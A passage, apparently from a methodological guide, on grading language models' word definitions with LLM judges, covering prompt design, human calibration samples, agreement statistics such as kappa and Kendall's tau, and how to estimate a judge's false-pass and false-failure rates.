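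Recording precision and recall for every answer lets a researcher apply several pass rules later without grading again. The Mainz rule corresponds roughly to a recall above zero. The Chinese rule also requires a precision of 100 and enough recall to include the core meaning. Choosing the rule for the main score in advance is still best, with results under the other rules reported to show how much the choice affects the score.

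### Showing or hiding the headword

The Mainz judge's prompt includes only the two definitions, while the Chinese judge's prompt also includes the headword. Leaving out the headword limits the judge to comparing the definitions and removes a possible reason to accept a wrong one. A judge that sees *Schimmes* may falsely connect it with *Schimmel*, as the tested model did, and accept "mould" even though the dictionary gives "hunger".

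Showing the judge the headword can clarify some ambiguous references, such as *Schleife* ("bow" or "loop") for *Schlobb*, but only if the judge can define the headword, and models can define very few Mainz words. Adding "made of ribbon" to the reference would be more reliable.

Chinese internet expressions are different because their form is often part of the explanation. People write *886* for "bye-bye" because the digits sound like it in Mandarin, and a reference that explains this is hard to follow without the digits. The answers also tend to reveal the headword. DeepSeek-V3.2's explanation of 大清药丸, a pun on a phrase meaning "the Qing dynasty is finished", begins by repeating the expression. To hide the headword, a program would have to replace it with a placeholder in every answer and reference.

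Hiding the headword therefore seems the better default for ordinary and dialect words, and showing it seems better for puns and abbreviations. Neither research group reports testing its judge both ways, so this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than test results.

The labels on the two texts also matter. The Mainz prompt identifies definition A as an LLM's and definition B as the dictionary's. The prompt has to identify the reference if the rule treats the two texts differently, as precision and recall do. It doesn't need to identify the other text as a language model's, and "answer" and "reference" would be more neutral labels.

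### Adding examples

An example sentence can also clear up an ambiguous reference. The invented sentence "She wore a red Schlobb in her hair" shows that the reference means a ribbon. But "flower" also fits the sentence, so a judge might pass it.

A judge that sees an example sentence can infer the word's meaning from it and grade against that instead of the dictionary. In the Chinese study, a single sentence enabled each of the three strong models to explain between 37 and 50 percent of the expressions that all three had failed. Zhao and colleagues had original example sentences for 492 entries but didn't give them to the judge.

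Graded examples are probably more useful. None of the four pass-or-fail prompts contains a sample answer with its correct verdict, although one or two would settle cases that "close" and "core meaning" leave open. A dialect prompt could show "wine" failing for "sour wine" and "a strong need to eat" passing for "hunger". The specificity rubric includes such an example for overlapping senses, using *hole*. The sample words should come from outside the test, so that the prompt doesn't give away the verdict on something the judge has to grade.

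### Asking for reasons

All four pass-or-fail judges reply with only a verdict. Meng and colleagues cap the reply at three tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. Short replies take less computation, which matters with 22,000 answers, and a program can read them easily.

Ide and colleagues instead have the judge write an assessment and then the score. The order is important because a language model writes from beginning to end. Reasons that come first can influence the verdict, while reasons that come afterwards can only justify it. (One of the prompts that Meng and colleagues used to select their training data puts the reason last.)

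Written steps help most with counting, since the judge has to check each sense and then calculate a percentage. Ide and colleagues examined 60 scores, four for each of 15 headwords, and found that every score followed from its assessment. They point out that this tested consistency, not whether the assessments were right.

Written reasons also show what the judge decided where the rule left room for judgment. One sense of 揺らぐ ("to shake, to waver") in the reference is that things or feelings become unstable, but a model's definition mentioned only the mind and thoughts. GPT-5.5 wrote that this was slightly narrower, then counted the sense as covered and gave 100 for recall. A researcher who wants narrower answers to fail could not spot this from the score alone, but can find it in the written reason and change the rubric.

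If asking the judge to give reasons for every answer is too expensive, the reasons are still worth collecting while drafting the prompt. The version that doesn't ask for reasons needs its own check against human grades, because removing them may change some verdicts.

### Allowing "partly right"

In Badanin and colleagues' prompt, a meaning can match the dictionary, partially align with it or differ from it. But the judge can only reply true or false, so it has to label every partial match as one or the other.

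Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a third label for answers to general and technical questions, not word meanings. Their judge gives 0 for no alignment with the reference, 2 for partial alignment and 4 for exact alignment. Each answer goes through two prompts that present the question, answer and reference in different orders, to reduce the influence of position. If the two scores are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the final score is

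$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right)$$

An average score of 0.5 can mean that both prompts led to a partial match, or that one led to an exact match and the other to no match. The second case is a disagreement that someone should review, so both verdicts are worth storing along with the average.

The human graders in that study used the same three levels. They counted an answer as "partly right", worth half credit, if it covered only part of the question, and gave no credit to one that conflicted with the facts. Under that rule, "knot" would get half credit as an explanation of *Schlobb*, and "bow, also a noose" would get none. Without such a definition, a judge could use "partly right" for any answer that is hard to grade.

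A third label also requires choosing a weight for partial matches. If a judge finds 50 answers right, 20 partly right and 30 wrong, the score is 50, 60 or 70 percent, depending on whether a partial match gets no credit, half credit or full credit. Reporting the three counts is more informative and shows how much of the result depends on borderline cases.

A judge can also use a finer scale. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, it scores accuracy and completeness separately from 1 to 5 and writes a rationale for each score. When GPT-4o was given only the buzzword, its explanations averaged 2.05 for accuracy and 1.62 for completeness. When it was also given posts that used the word and a method for analyzing them, the averages rose to 2.95 and 2.92. The additions improved completeness more than accuracy, which a single score would have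 hidden. A five-point scale still needs a cutoff if the final question is yes or no. To determine whether a model knew a buzzword at all, the researchers treated scores below 3 as a sign that it didn't and had people review the results.

### Choosing the prompt language

The Mainz prompt is in German and the Chinese study's prompt is in Chinese, so each is in the same language as the definitions its judge compares. Native speakers who check the verdicts can then check the instructions too. Examples in that language also make it easier to write a rule about small differences in meaning.

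Badanin and colleagues use English instructions for dictionary text in nine languages. Because the prompt is the same for all nine, differences in results between languages can't come from how it was translated, though the judge may still follow it better for some languages than for others. A prompt that mixes languages can also lead the judge to mix them in its reply. For 揺らぐ, GPT-5.5 wrote its assessments of precision, recall and specificity in English but its assessment of guideline compliance in Japanese.

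There is little evidence that either an English prompt or a translated one gives better verdicts on definitions. Researchers studying one language have no strong reason to write the prompt in another. Those studying several could grade a small sample with both prompts and look closely at the answers where the verdict changes.

### Fixing the format and failing empty answers

A program has to turn each reply into a verdict, so the prompt should prescribe the reply's exact form. It is safest if neither label contains the other, as with the Mainz labels, GLEICH and UNTERSCHIEDLICH. If the label for a failure were UNGLEICH ("unequal"), a program searching for GLEICH would count every failure as a pass. "Correct" and "incorrect" have the same problem in English.

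Asking for several verdicts at once saves money but risks matching verdicts to the wrong meanings. Badanin and colleagues' judge returns a list of five true or false values without repeating the meanings. If it leaves one out, there is no way to identify which one is missing, and if it swaps two, nothing in the output shows the error. Numbering the verdicts or sending each meaning separately would help.

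Badanin and colleagues discard cases where the judge's reply is in the wrong form, and also cases where the tested model fails to produce five meanings. A malformed reply from the judge is no evidence about the tested model, so the program should ask the judge again. A malformed answer is the tested model's own failure, however, and discarding those cases can inflate its score. If 60 of 100 answers are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are unusable, the model scores 75 percent when the unusable answers are discarded and 60 percent when they count as failures. Ide and colleagues keep answers in the wrong format in the total by treating them as empty lists.

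Empty answers should never reach the judge. Zhao and colleagues told the judge in its prompt to fail them, but it still passed a few, so their code sets the score of every empty or degenerate answer to 0, whatever the verdict. A one-line check does this without error and at no cost. The same code can fail answers that contain only spaces, punctuation or the headword, as well as replies such as "I don't know this word". It can also set the precision of an empty list, which would otherwise be zero divided by zero.

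### Trying out the wording

Even with careful drafting, you can't predict how a judge will respond to a prompt. Badanin and colleagues wrote 11 versions of their judge's prompt and tried them on four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with native speakers ranged from 63 to 77 percent, depending only on the prompt. Each model did best with a different version, so a prompt that works well for one may not be the best for another. A program that rewrites prompts automatically brought no improvement.

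The prompt that scores best on a sample of hand-graded answers tends to look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck with those particular answers. Researchers should therefore choose the prompt using one set of hand-graded answers, stop changing it, and then measure the judge's errors on another set.

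## Grading a sample by hand and comparing the judge with people

To find out how often a judge is wrong, people have to grade some of the same answers. The value of this comparison depends on which answers they grade and what they know while grading. The studies that used dictionary judges made the comparison in quite different ways, and several published agreement figures that are hard to interpret because a step is missing.

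### Drawing the sample

The sample should cover every model whose score the study will report. Ide and colleagues checked their judge only on GPT-4o's definitions of 100 headwords, then used it to score four other models and Wiktionary. These definitions were mostly good (graders gave them an average of about 88 out of 100), so the check provides little evidence about how the judge scores bad ones. Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from all 18 of the models they tested, including some that could explain almost none of the expressions.

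They also stratified the sample, drawing separately from each of their nine categories of expression. One category, characters split into their parts, such as 彳亍 for 行 ("okay"), has only 23 of the 4,759 expressions, so a random sample of 1,000 answers would have included about five from it. But small categories count for too much in a stratified sample unless the researchers weight the results, as in the test with native speakers' own definitions.

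It can also help to sample passes and failures separately. In the Mainz test, even the best model passed on only 6 percent of the words, so a random sample of 100 of its answers would include about six passes, far too few to tell how trustworthy a pass is.

A sample of 1,000 answers is more than large enough. If the judge and the graders agree on 95 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 93.5 to 96 percent. With 100 answers, it would run from 89 to 98 percent.

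Graders can divide most of a sample between them if they all grade a shared part of it. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of essay scoring, two English tutors both scored 24 essays and divided another 72 between them. Each tutor scored 60 essays instead of 96, and the researchers could still use the shared essays to measure how well the tutors agreed. For pass-or-fail verdicts, 24 shared answers would be too few. If two people agreed on 22 of them, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 74 to 98 percent.

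### What the graders should see

The graders should have the same reference and the same rule for a match as the judge, and they should see the headword only if the judge does. Otherwise some disagreements will only reflect differences in the material.

This seems to have happened in the Chinese study, where the graders' instructions covered an expression's origin and the judge's prompt didn't. The researchers found that the judge and the graders mostly disagreed over borderline answers, such as those that gave the approximate meaning but missed the source form. In some of these cases, the judge and the graders may each have followed their own instructions correctly.

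The graders shouldn't see the judge's verdict. Someone who knows that the judge failed an answer will look harder for a fault in it, so any agreement would partly come from having seen the verdict. It's best to hide the name of the tested model too, since people expect better answers from a famous model. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, two graders compared pairs of definitions without knowing which model or method had produced each one.

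Graders have to know which text is the reference, so not everything can be hidden from them. *NEON* (Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues, 2025), a study of new Polish words, therefore split the work into two phases. Three annotators first compared definitions by models with definitions by people, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers then revealed which definitions the models had written, and the annotators graded those against the human ones. If they had graded first, the annotators would have recognized the models' definitions during the comparison.

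People who know a word well may overrule a reference they think is wrong. If they do this without saying so, the resulting disagreement will be counted as the judge's error, even though the judge followed its instructions. It's better to ask people to grade against the reference as it stands and report their doubts separately, as Ide and colleagues did.

### From separate grades to one verdict

If only one person grades the sample, a disagreement with the judge doesn't show which of them was wrong. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh, 2025) studied how models define words with several meanings, such as *bat*, when asked to keep the language simple. One of the researchers and the judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled the same 450 responses. They agreed in 93.33 percent of cases on whether a response gave one meaning or several, and in 86.44 percent on whether it signalled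 that the word might have other meanings or asked for context. The study didn't check whether the definitions were right.

At least two people should grade each shared answer, without discussing it first. A third grader makes the final verdict more reliable. If three graders are each right about 90 percent of answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97 percent. Real graders tend to make mistakes on the same difficult answers, so the gain is usually smaller. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that one person's ratings of interpretations of what a speaker had meant had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, but that the averages of several people's ratings were acceptable.

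When the grades differ, researchers need a way to settle on a verdict. Zhao and colleagues took the majority of three. The two graders in the buzzword study discussed each pair of definitions they disagreed on, and recorded a tie if they couldn't reach a consensus. A third option is to give the disputed answers to a more experienced person. Discussion is the most useful method while the rule is still new, because it reveals what the rule doesn't settle, but a confident grader can persuade the other to give in. Whichever method researchers choose, they need to keep the original grades to calculate the agreement between people.

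The original grades also show which answers split the graders two to one. If the judge mostly disagrees with the majority on those answers, the rule probably needs to be clearer. If it disagrees on answers where all three graders agreed, the problem is more likely to be the judge.

Practice helps human graders agree, but not always enough. The four native speakers who graded for Ide and colleagues had a background in language technology and used the same rubrics as the judge, and the researchers corrected their misunderstandings after the first 15 headwords. One grader still agreed so little with the others that the researchers excluded that person's scores. The researchers suggest screening future graders by comparing their scores with a prepared set.

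Screening graders beforehand is better than dropping the one who agrees least with the others afterwards, which almost guarantees that the rest will agree more. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language learners' writing, reports a substantial rise in measured reliability after its researchers kept only 12 of 80 raters, chosen by how well their scores fitted a statistical model. The agreement among the three remaining Japanese graders is therefore probably higher than four people with the same training would normally reach. Excluding the fourth grader made it harder for the judge to match the agreement among people, but it may also have removed the person with whom the judge agreed least. Publishing the figures with and without that grader would have shown which effect was larger.

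### How much careful people disagree

The Polish study illustrates how much graders can differ in strictness. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 each defined 81 words that a University of Warsaw dictionary project had registered in 2024, using five example sentences per word. The judge, GPT-4o, passed 71 of Llama's definitions and 78 of DeepSeek's. Two of the three human annotators were stricter than the judge. The third was more lenient, and passed 79 of Llama's definitions and all 81 of DeepSeek's.

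All three annotators agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, that DeepSeek did better. But GPT-4o put Llama's accuracy at 88 percent, while the most lenient annotator's verdicts would raise it to 98 percent and the other two annotators' would lower it. Without a rule for combining the annotators' verdicts, there is no single human score to compare with the judge's.

Tomaszewska and colleagues report only totals, which can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers. The judge failed 10 of Llama's definitions and the lenient annotator failed 2. If those 2 were among the judge's 10, they disagreed about 8 definitions. If neither was, they disagreed about 12. The totals therefore show only that they agreed on between 85 and 90 percent of Llama's definitions.

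In the buzzword study, people disagreed even about which of two definitions was better. The two graders could choose a winner or declare a tie, and they made the same choice in 71.5 percent of cases for accuracy and 61.9 percent for completeness. They also scored each definition from 1 to 5. Their agreement on these scores was about 0.68 for both qualities, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works for scores as well as verdicts and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

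Older research on word meanings found even less agreement. Ide and colleagues cite two studies in which people decided which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. Agreement between annotators was 0.35 in a 2004 English dataset. In a 2013 comparison of several ways to collect such labels, even the best method produced agreement values between 0.22 and 0.51. Choosing among closely related senses is probably harder than comparing an answer with a reference, but it would still be unreasonable to expect a judge to agree perfectly with people on questions of meaning.

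Zhao and colleagues had three people grade every answer in their sample but did not report how often the three agreed. Their judge agreed with the majority of graders on 95 percent of answers, but there is no human figure to compare this with. They published an agreement rate only for a different task, sorting the expressions into categories, where all three annotators chose the same category 78 percent of the time.

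### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

A high percentage of agreement can also come from a lopsided sample. If graders fail 90 of 100 answers, a program that fails everything without reading it agrees with them 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the judge and the graders had each given out the same number of passes as they really did, but at random. Then

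$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the judge passes a share $j$ of the answers and the graders pass a share $g$, two random verdicts are both passes with probability $jg$ and both failures with probability $(1-j)(1-g)$, so

$$p_e = jg + (1-j)(1-g)$$

Zhao and colleagues report an agreement of 95 percent and a kappa of 0.74. They don't report the chance agreement, but it follows from these two figures by rearranging the first formula:

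$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.95 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.81$$

If the judge and the graders passed the same share $g$ of the answers, then $g^2 + (1-g)^2 = 0.81$, so $g$ is about 0.89 or 0.11. That means about nine in ten verdicts were passes, or about nine in ten were fails. The two shares can't have differed by more than five points, because a larger gap would have pushed the agreement below 95 percent.

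A judge that gave every answer the more common verdict would therefore have agreed with the graders about 89 percent of the time. The real judge did six points better, which is a considerable improvement but much smaller than the 45 points by which it would beat coin-tossing.

The agreement of 95 percent and the kappa of 0.74 also don't fit the rest of the study very well. The 18 models passed on 33 percent of the expressions on average, and on about 23 percent even in the hardest category. If a third of the answers in the sample were passes, an agreement of 95 percent would give a kappa of about 0.89, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean an agreement of only 88 or 89 percent. So either the sample had a much larger share of failures than the full results, or one of the two figures is wrong. The sample could have had that many failures if most of its answers came from the weakest models, such as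 the Llama 3.2 family, which scored between 5 and 13 percent. The four counts of passes and failures by judge and graders would show which explanation is right, and every study of this kind should print them.

Ellinger and colleagues published an even more extreme case. They asked the models for definitions using three prompts, one of which asked for an explanation suited to a five-year-old. For the 150 responses to that prompt, the judge and the researcher agreed 94.67 percent of the time on whether a response signalled other meanings or asked for context, but the kappa was 0.17. Only one set of counts fits both figures: they agreed that 141 responses had no such signal, and of the nine in which at least one of them saw a signal, they agreed on one.

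The kappa is more informative than the percentage here, but it depends on very few answers. If the two graders had agreed on a second signal instead of disagreeing about it, the kappa would have doubled to 0.34. When one verdict is this rare, grading more answers of the rare kind would make the kappa more reliable.

In the Polish study, the lenient annotator passed all 81 of DeepSeek's definitions and the judge passed 78, so they agreed on 96 percent of them, but kappa was exactly 0. When one side never fails anything, the comparison can't show whether the two would recognize the same bad answers, so the kappa of 0 doesn't mean that either was guessing.

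Pooling different groups of answers can raise the kappa. For the label about other meanings, Ellinger and colleagues obtained 0.17 for the child-level prompt, 0.65 for the simple-language prompt and 0.49 for the ordinary one, but 0.71 for all three together. The signals were common in responses to the ordinary prompt and nearly absent from those for children, so the judge gets a higher pooled kappa for telling these groups apart, which is easy. Pooling strong and weak models can have the same effect. If a study is meant to compare strong models with each other, the kappa for those models' answers matters more than the kappa for the whole sample.

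For the same reasons, similar kappas from different studies don't imply equally good judges. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) had GPT-4 grade models' definitions of 750 recent English words against definitions by people, a setup that Tomaszewska and colleagues later largely adopted. It reported a kappa of 0.744 between GPT-4 and people, practically the same as in the Chinese study two years later. But some answers are much easier to grade than others. An *angel shot* is a coded order that tells a bartender a customer is in danger, and one model defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. Any competent judge would fail that answer, so the same judge would get a higher kappa on a sample full of such answers than on a sample of near misses, like "wine" for "sour wine".

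### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

Kappa in this form suits pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge used by Ide and colleagues gives each headword scores from 0 to 100, so they measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order the same items. It takes every possible pair of headwords and checks whether both graders gave the higher score to the same one. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, and there are no ties,

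$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Suppose the judge gives three words 100, 75 and 50 points, and a person gives them 100, 50 and 75. They order two of the three pairs of words the same way and one pair the opposite way, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or one third. Tau is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

The figures below are averages over the three remaining graders or the three pairs they form. For BLEU and BERTScore, which came in several variants, the table shows the best result in each column.

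| Agreement (tau) | Average of all four scores | Precision | Recall | Sense specificity | Guideline compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with people | 0.674 | 0.563 | 0.539 | 0.468 | 0.919 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with people | 0.556 | 0.483 | 0.256 | 0.468 | 0.919 |
| BERTScore with people | 0.329 | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.203 |
| BLEU with people | 0.312 | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.269 | 0.114 |
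| People with each other | 0.577 | 0.533 | 0.465 | 0.532 | 0.838 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.674 would mean that GPT-5.5 and a person ordered about 84 percent of the pairs the same way, compared with 79 percent for two people. Many definitions tied with full marks, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

GPT-5.5 agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other on every score except sense specificity, which requires the judge to decide which definitions overlap. Its smallest lead, 0.03 on precision, means little with fewer than 100 headwords. The average of all four scores is less relevant to word knowledge because it includes guideline compliance. Precision and recall support the more modest conclusion that GPT-5.5 agreed with people about as well as another person would.

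Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same rubrics, came close to the human figure on the average score but reached only 0.256 on recall. A researcher who looked only at the average could have chosen it to measure how many senses a model can define, the quality it judged worst. Yet Ide and colleagues found that it wrote better definitions than GPT-5.5. Being good at defining words evidently doesn't make a model good at grading definitions, so each candidate judge needs its own check.

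BLEU and BERTScore did far worse. Several variants even had slightly negative agreement with people on precision or recall, so they didn't help identify which entries covered the right senses. Ide and colleagues point out that neither measure was designed for these criteria, but even on the average score, the two measures' agreement with people was only about half that of GPT-5.5.

Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure differences in strictness. A judge that scored every explanation 20 points lower than a person did would have a tau of 1 but make every tested model look much worse. It's therefore worth comparing the average scores too. GPT-5.5 gave 87.0 points on average and the three human graders gave 87.1, 89.0 and 88.5, so the judge was about as strict as the strictest person.

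In the buzzword study, the judge graded accuracy more strictly than people did. The judge, based on GPT-4o, agreed well with people by Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.76 for accuracy and 0.69 for completeness. But across the three methods and four models compared, its accuracy scores averaged 2.64 out of 5, while people's averaged 3.02. If the researchers had reported the share of definitions scoring at least 3, the result would have depended heavily on whose scores they used.

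The judge and people can even rank systems differently when the scores are close. For definitions by Qwen2-7B, the smallest model in that comparison, the judge rated the researchers' own method the most accurate of the three, while people rated it the least accurate. The judge's averages ranged from 2.24 to 2.31, and people's from 2.55 to 2.63. A judge can agree closely with people overall and still be too imprecise to separate systems this close.

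### Agreeing as well as another person

A good judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat human agreement as a ceiling. Suppose that two graders are each right about 90 percent of answers and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 81 percent of answers and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. A judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 90 percent. This could explain why GPT-5.5 agreed with the graders more often than they agreed with each other, if it made fewer careless mistakes than they did.

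Comparing the judge with a majority vote can make it look better than the human graders when it isn't, because the majority is right more often than any one of them. Suppose the judge, like each grader, is right 90 percent of the time. The majority of three graders is right about 97 percent of the time, so the judge will agree with it on 88 percent of answers, while two graders agree with each other on only 82 percent. Ide and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the judge with each grader separately and averaging the results. Another way is to compare each grader with the majority of the others, and the judge with the same majority.

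The alphas in the buzzword study may not be a fair comparison. On accuracy, the alpha between the judge and people was 0.76, higher than the 0.68 between the two graders. But the researchers averaged the two graders' scores to get a final score for each definition. If they compared the judge with this average, some of the judge's higher agreement comes from the averaging.

In other kinds of grading, LLM judges still fall short of people. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of academic English by second-language writers, found that two human assessors almost always agreed more than a human and a model did. This doesn't contradict the Japanese result, because an essay gives assessors much more to weigh than a one-line definition and there is no reference to compare it with. But it suggests that a judge's success with definitions may not extend to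 longer answers, such as an explanation with usage notes and examples.

The same study found that the models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people. Agreement from a second judge model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a second person, because the two models may share biases.

People can share mistakes too. When Zhao and colleagues sorted their expressions into categories, a senior reviewer settled the 22 percent on which the three annotators had disagreed. The reviewer then rechecked the whole collection and changed another 4 percent of the labels, presumably including some on which all three had agreed. Grading explanations is a different task, but a grading sample could also contain unanimous errors. Agreement figures would not reveal them, because three graders and a judge who all overlook the same error still agree perfectly. Catching such errors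 requires someone who knows the words well to recheck some of the unanimous verdicts.

A judge can agree with a person as often as two people agree with each other and still distort the tested model's score. Suppose two people grade 100 answers and disagree about 10, with each passing 5 that the other fails. They give the model the same score. If the judge also disagrees with one of them about 10 answers but passes all 10, the agreement is still 90 percent, and the judge's score is 10 points higher than that person's.

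## Measuring how often the judge passes wrong answers and fails right ones

An agreement figure doesn't show how many disagreements were false passes and how many were false failures, or how many right and wrong answers the judge graded.

The judge in the Chinese study had 50 disagreements in a sample of 1,000 answers. Zhao and colleagues describe it as leaning lenient, so in an extreme case all 50 could have been false passes. The same agreement and kappa would then fit a sample with about 920 wrong answers, of which the judge passed 5 percent, or one with about 130 wrong answers, of which it passed 38 percent. The higher rate is unlikely because most answers in the full test failed.

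### Four rates from one table

The two-by-two table of right passes, false passes, false failures and right failures gives four rates. Two of them start from the graders' verdict:

$$\text{false-pass rate} = \frac{\text{false passes}}{\text{false passes} + \text{right failures}}$$

$$\text{false-failure rate} = \frac{\text{false failures}}{\text{false failures} + \text{right passes}}$$

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-failure rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The other two start from the judge's verdict:

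$$\text{pass precision} = \frac{\text{right passes}}{\text{right passes} + \text{false passes}}$$

$$\text{failure precision} = \frac{\text{right failures}}{\text{right failures} + \text{false failures}}$$

These are the shares of the judge's passes and failures that the graders confirm.

A judge with a false-pass rate of 2 percent can have a pass precision far from 98 percent, though the two measures are easy to confuse. Suppose a judge passes 2 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of right ones. It grades 1,000 answers from a weak model, which is right 5 percent of the time, and 1,000 from a strong model, which is right 90 percent of the time.

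| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right passes | 45 | 810 |
| False passes | 19 | 2 |
| False failures | 5 | 90 |
| Right failures | 931 | 98 |
| Agreement with graders | 97.6% | 90.8% |
| Pass precision | 70% | 99.8% |
| Failure precision | 99.5% | 52% |
| Judge's score for the model | 6.4% | 81.2% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. Its pass verdicts are less reliable for the weak model because more of that model's answers are wrong, and its fail verdicts are nearly useless for the strong model because few of that model's answers deserve to fail. Precision measured on one model's answers therefore doesn't apply to a model of very different ability.

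Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for these reasons that researchers should choose a judge by its false-pass and false-failure rates. They use the medical terms sensitivity, which is 100 percent minus the false-failure rate, and specificity, which is 100 percent minus the false-pass rate. In one of their examples, two judges are compared on a safety test with 83 violations among 1,000 responses. The judge with 90 percent agreement found only 47 of the violations, while the judge with 85 percent agreement found 63.

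They also object to kappa, although *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends it over raw agreement. Kappa changes with the share of right answers, and can fall towards zero even for a judge that grades the rarer kind of answer well.

They prefer to summarize a judge's performance with balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 94 percent for the judge in the table. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 percent is the share of a true difference between two models that shows up in the judge's scores, here 88 percent. The true difference between the two models in the table is 85 points, and the judge's scores differ by 74.8 points, which is 88 percent of 85.

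Balanced accuracy suits a study that only compares models. When the score itself has to be accurate, the two error rates matter by different amounts. If 6 percent of the answers are right, as in Mainz, raising the false-pass rate by one percentage point raises the score by 0.94 points, while raising the false-failure rate by one point lowers it by only 0.06 points.

The argument also assumes that the two rates are the same for every tested model, which may not be true. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tested models on riddles rather than definitions, found that its two judges were lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0 percent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9 percent of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. It's safer to measure the rates separately for at least one weak and one strong model.

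### Sampling at random and sampling by verdict

A researcher can estimate all four rates from a calibration sample that both people and the judge grade. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity. But which rates a researcher can calculate directly from the sample depends on how the answers were selected.

If the researcher draws answers at random, the four cells have the same proportions as in the full results, apart from chance, so all four rates can be calculated directly from the sample. But one kind of answer may be very rare. To collect 100 right answers from the best Mainz model, the researcher would have to grade about 1,700, nearly the whole test.

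Sampling by verdict means drawing a fixed number of passes and a fixed number of failures. This gives pass precision and failure precision directly and makes good use of the graders' time when passes are rare. It doesn't give the false-pass and false-failure rates directly, because the sample contains far more passes than the full results do. To get them, the researcher has to scale each group back up to its real size. If the judge gave $P$ passes and $F$ failures in the full results, and the sample shows a pass precision of $p$ and a failure precision of $f$, then

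$$\text{false-pass rate} = \frac{P(1-p)}{P(1-p) + Ff}$$

$$\text{false-failure rate} = \frac{F(1-f)}{F(1-f) + Pp}$$

Medical researchers call the error of skipping this step verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the people biopsied, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. Scaling each group up to its full size gives a detection rate of only about 67 of 117 cases, or 57 percent.

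### The Mainz hand check

In the Mainz study, Bui and colleagues sampled 50 answers that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed, and checked them by hand. They confirmed 46 of the passes and all 50 failures, so precision was 92 percent for passes and 100 percent for failures.

The best model tested had 116 passes and 1,735 failures, an accuracy of 6.27 percent. If 8 percent of its passes are wrong, about 9 are false passes and 107 are right answers, so its true accuracy would be 5.8 percent.

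The scaling greatly changes the false-pass rate. The judge passed 4 of the 54 wrong answers in the hand-checked sample, which would suggest a rate of 7.4 percent. In the model's full results, it passed about 9 of 1,744, or 0.5 percent.

Bui and colleagues don't report which of the 12 models wrote the 100 answers, so applying these rates to one model assumes its answers were typical. That assumption is somewhat doubtful because the best-performing model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, was also the judge.

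The 46 confirmed passes also leave some uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for pass precision runs from 81 to 97 percent, which corresponds to between 94 and 112 right answers among the 116 passes. That is few enough passes that the researchers could read them all and count the false passes for this model exactly.

### What 50 failures without an error can rule out

The uncertainty about the failures is much larger, although the hand check found nothing wrong with them. The usual formula for an error bar hides this. For a share $s$ measured on $n$ answers, it gives

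$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If $s$ is zero, so is the error bar, as if 50 correct verdicts had proved that the judge never fails a right answer. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the formula for this reason. They found it too narrow in less extreme cases as well: in simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes. (It is also the source of the 81 to 97 percent above.)

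When a sample contains no errors at all, the limit is simple to work out. If a share $r$ of all the failures are wrong, the chance of drawing $n$ failures without finding a wrong one is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that the sample can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered a side effect, and warns that finding no side effects doesn't show that a treatment has none.

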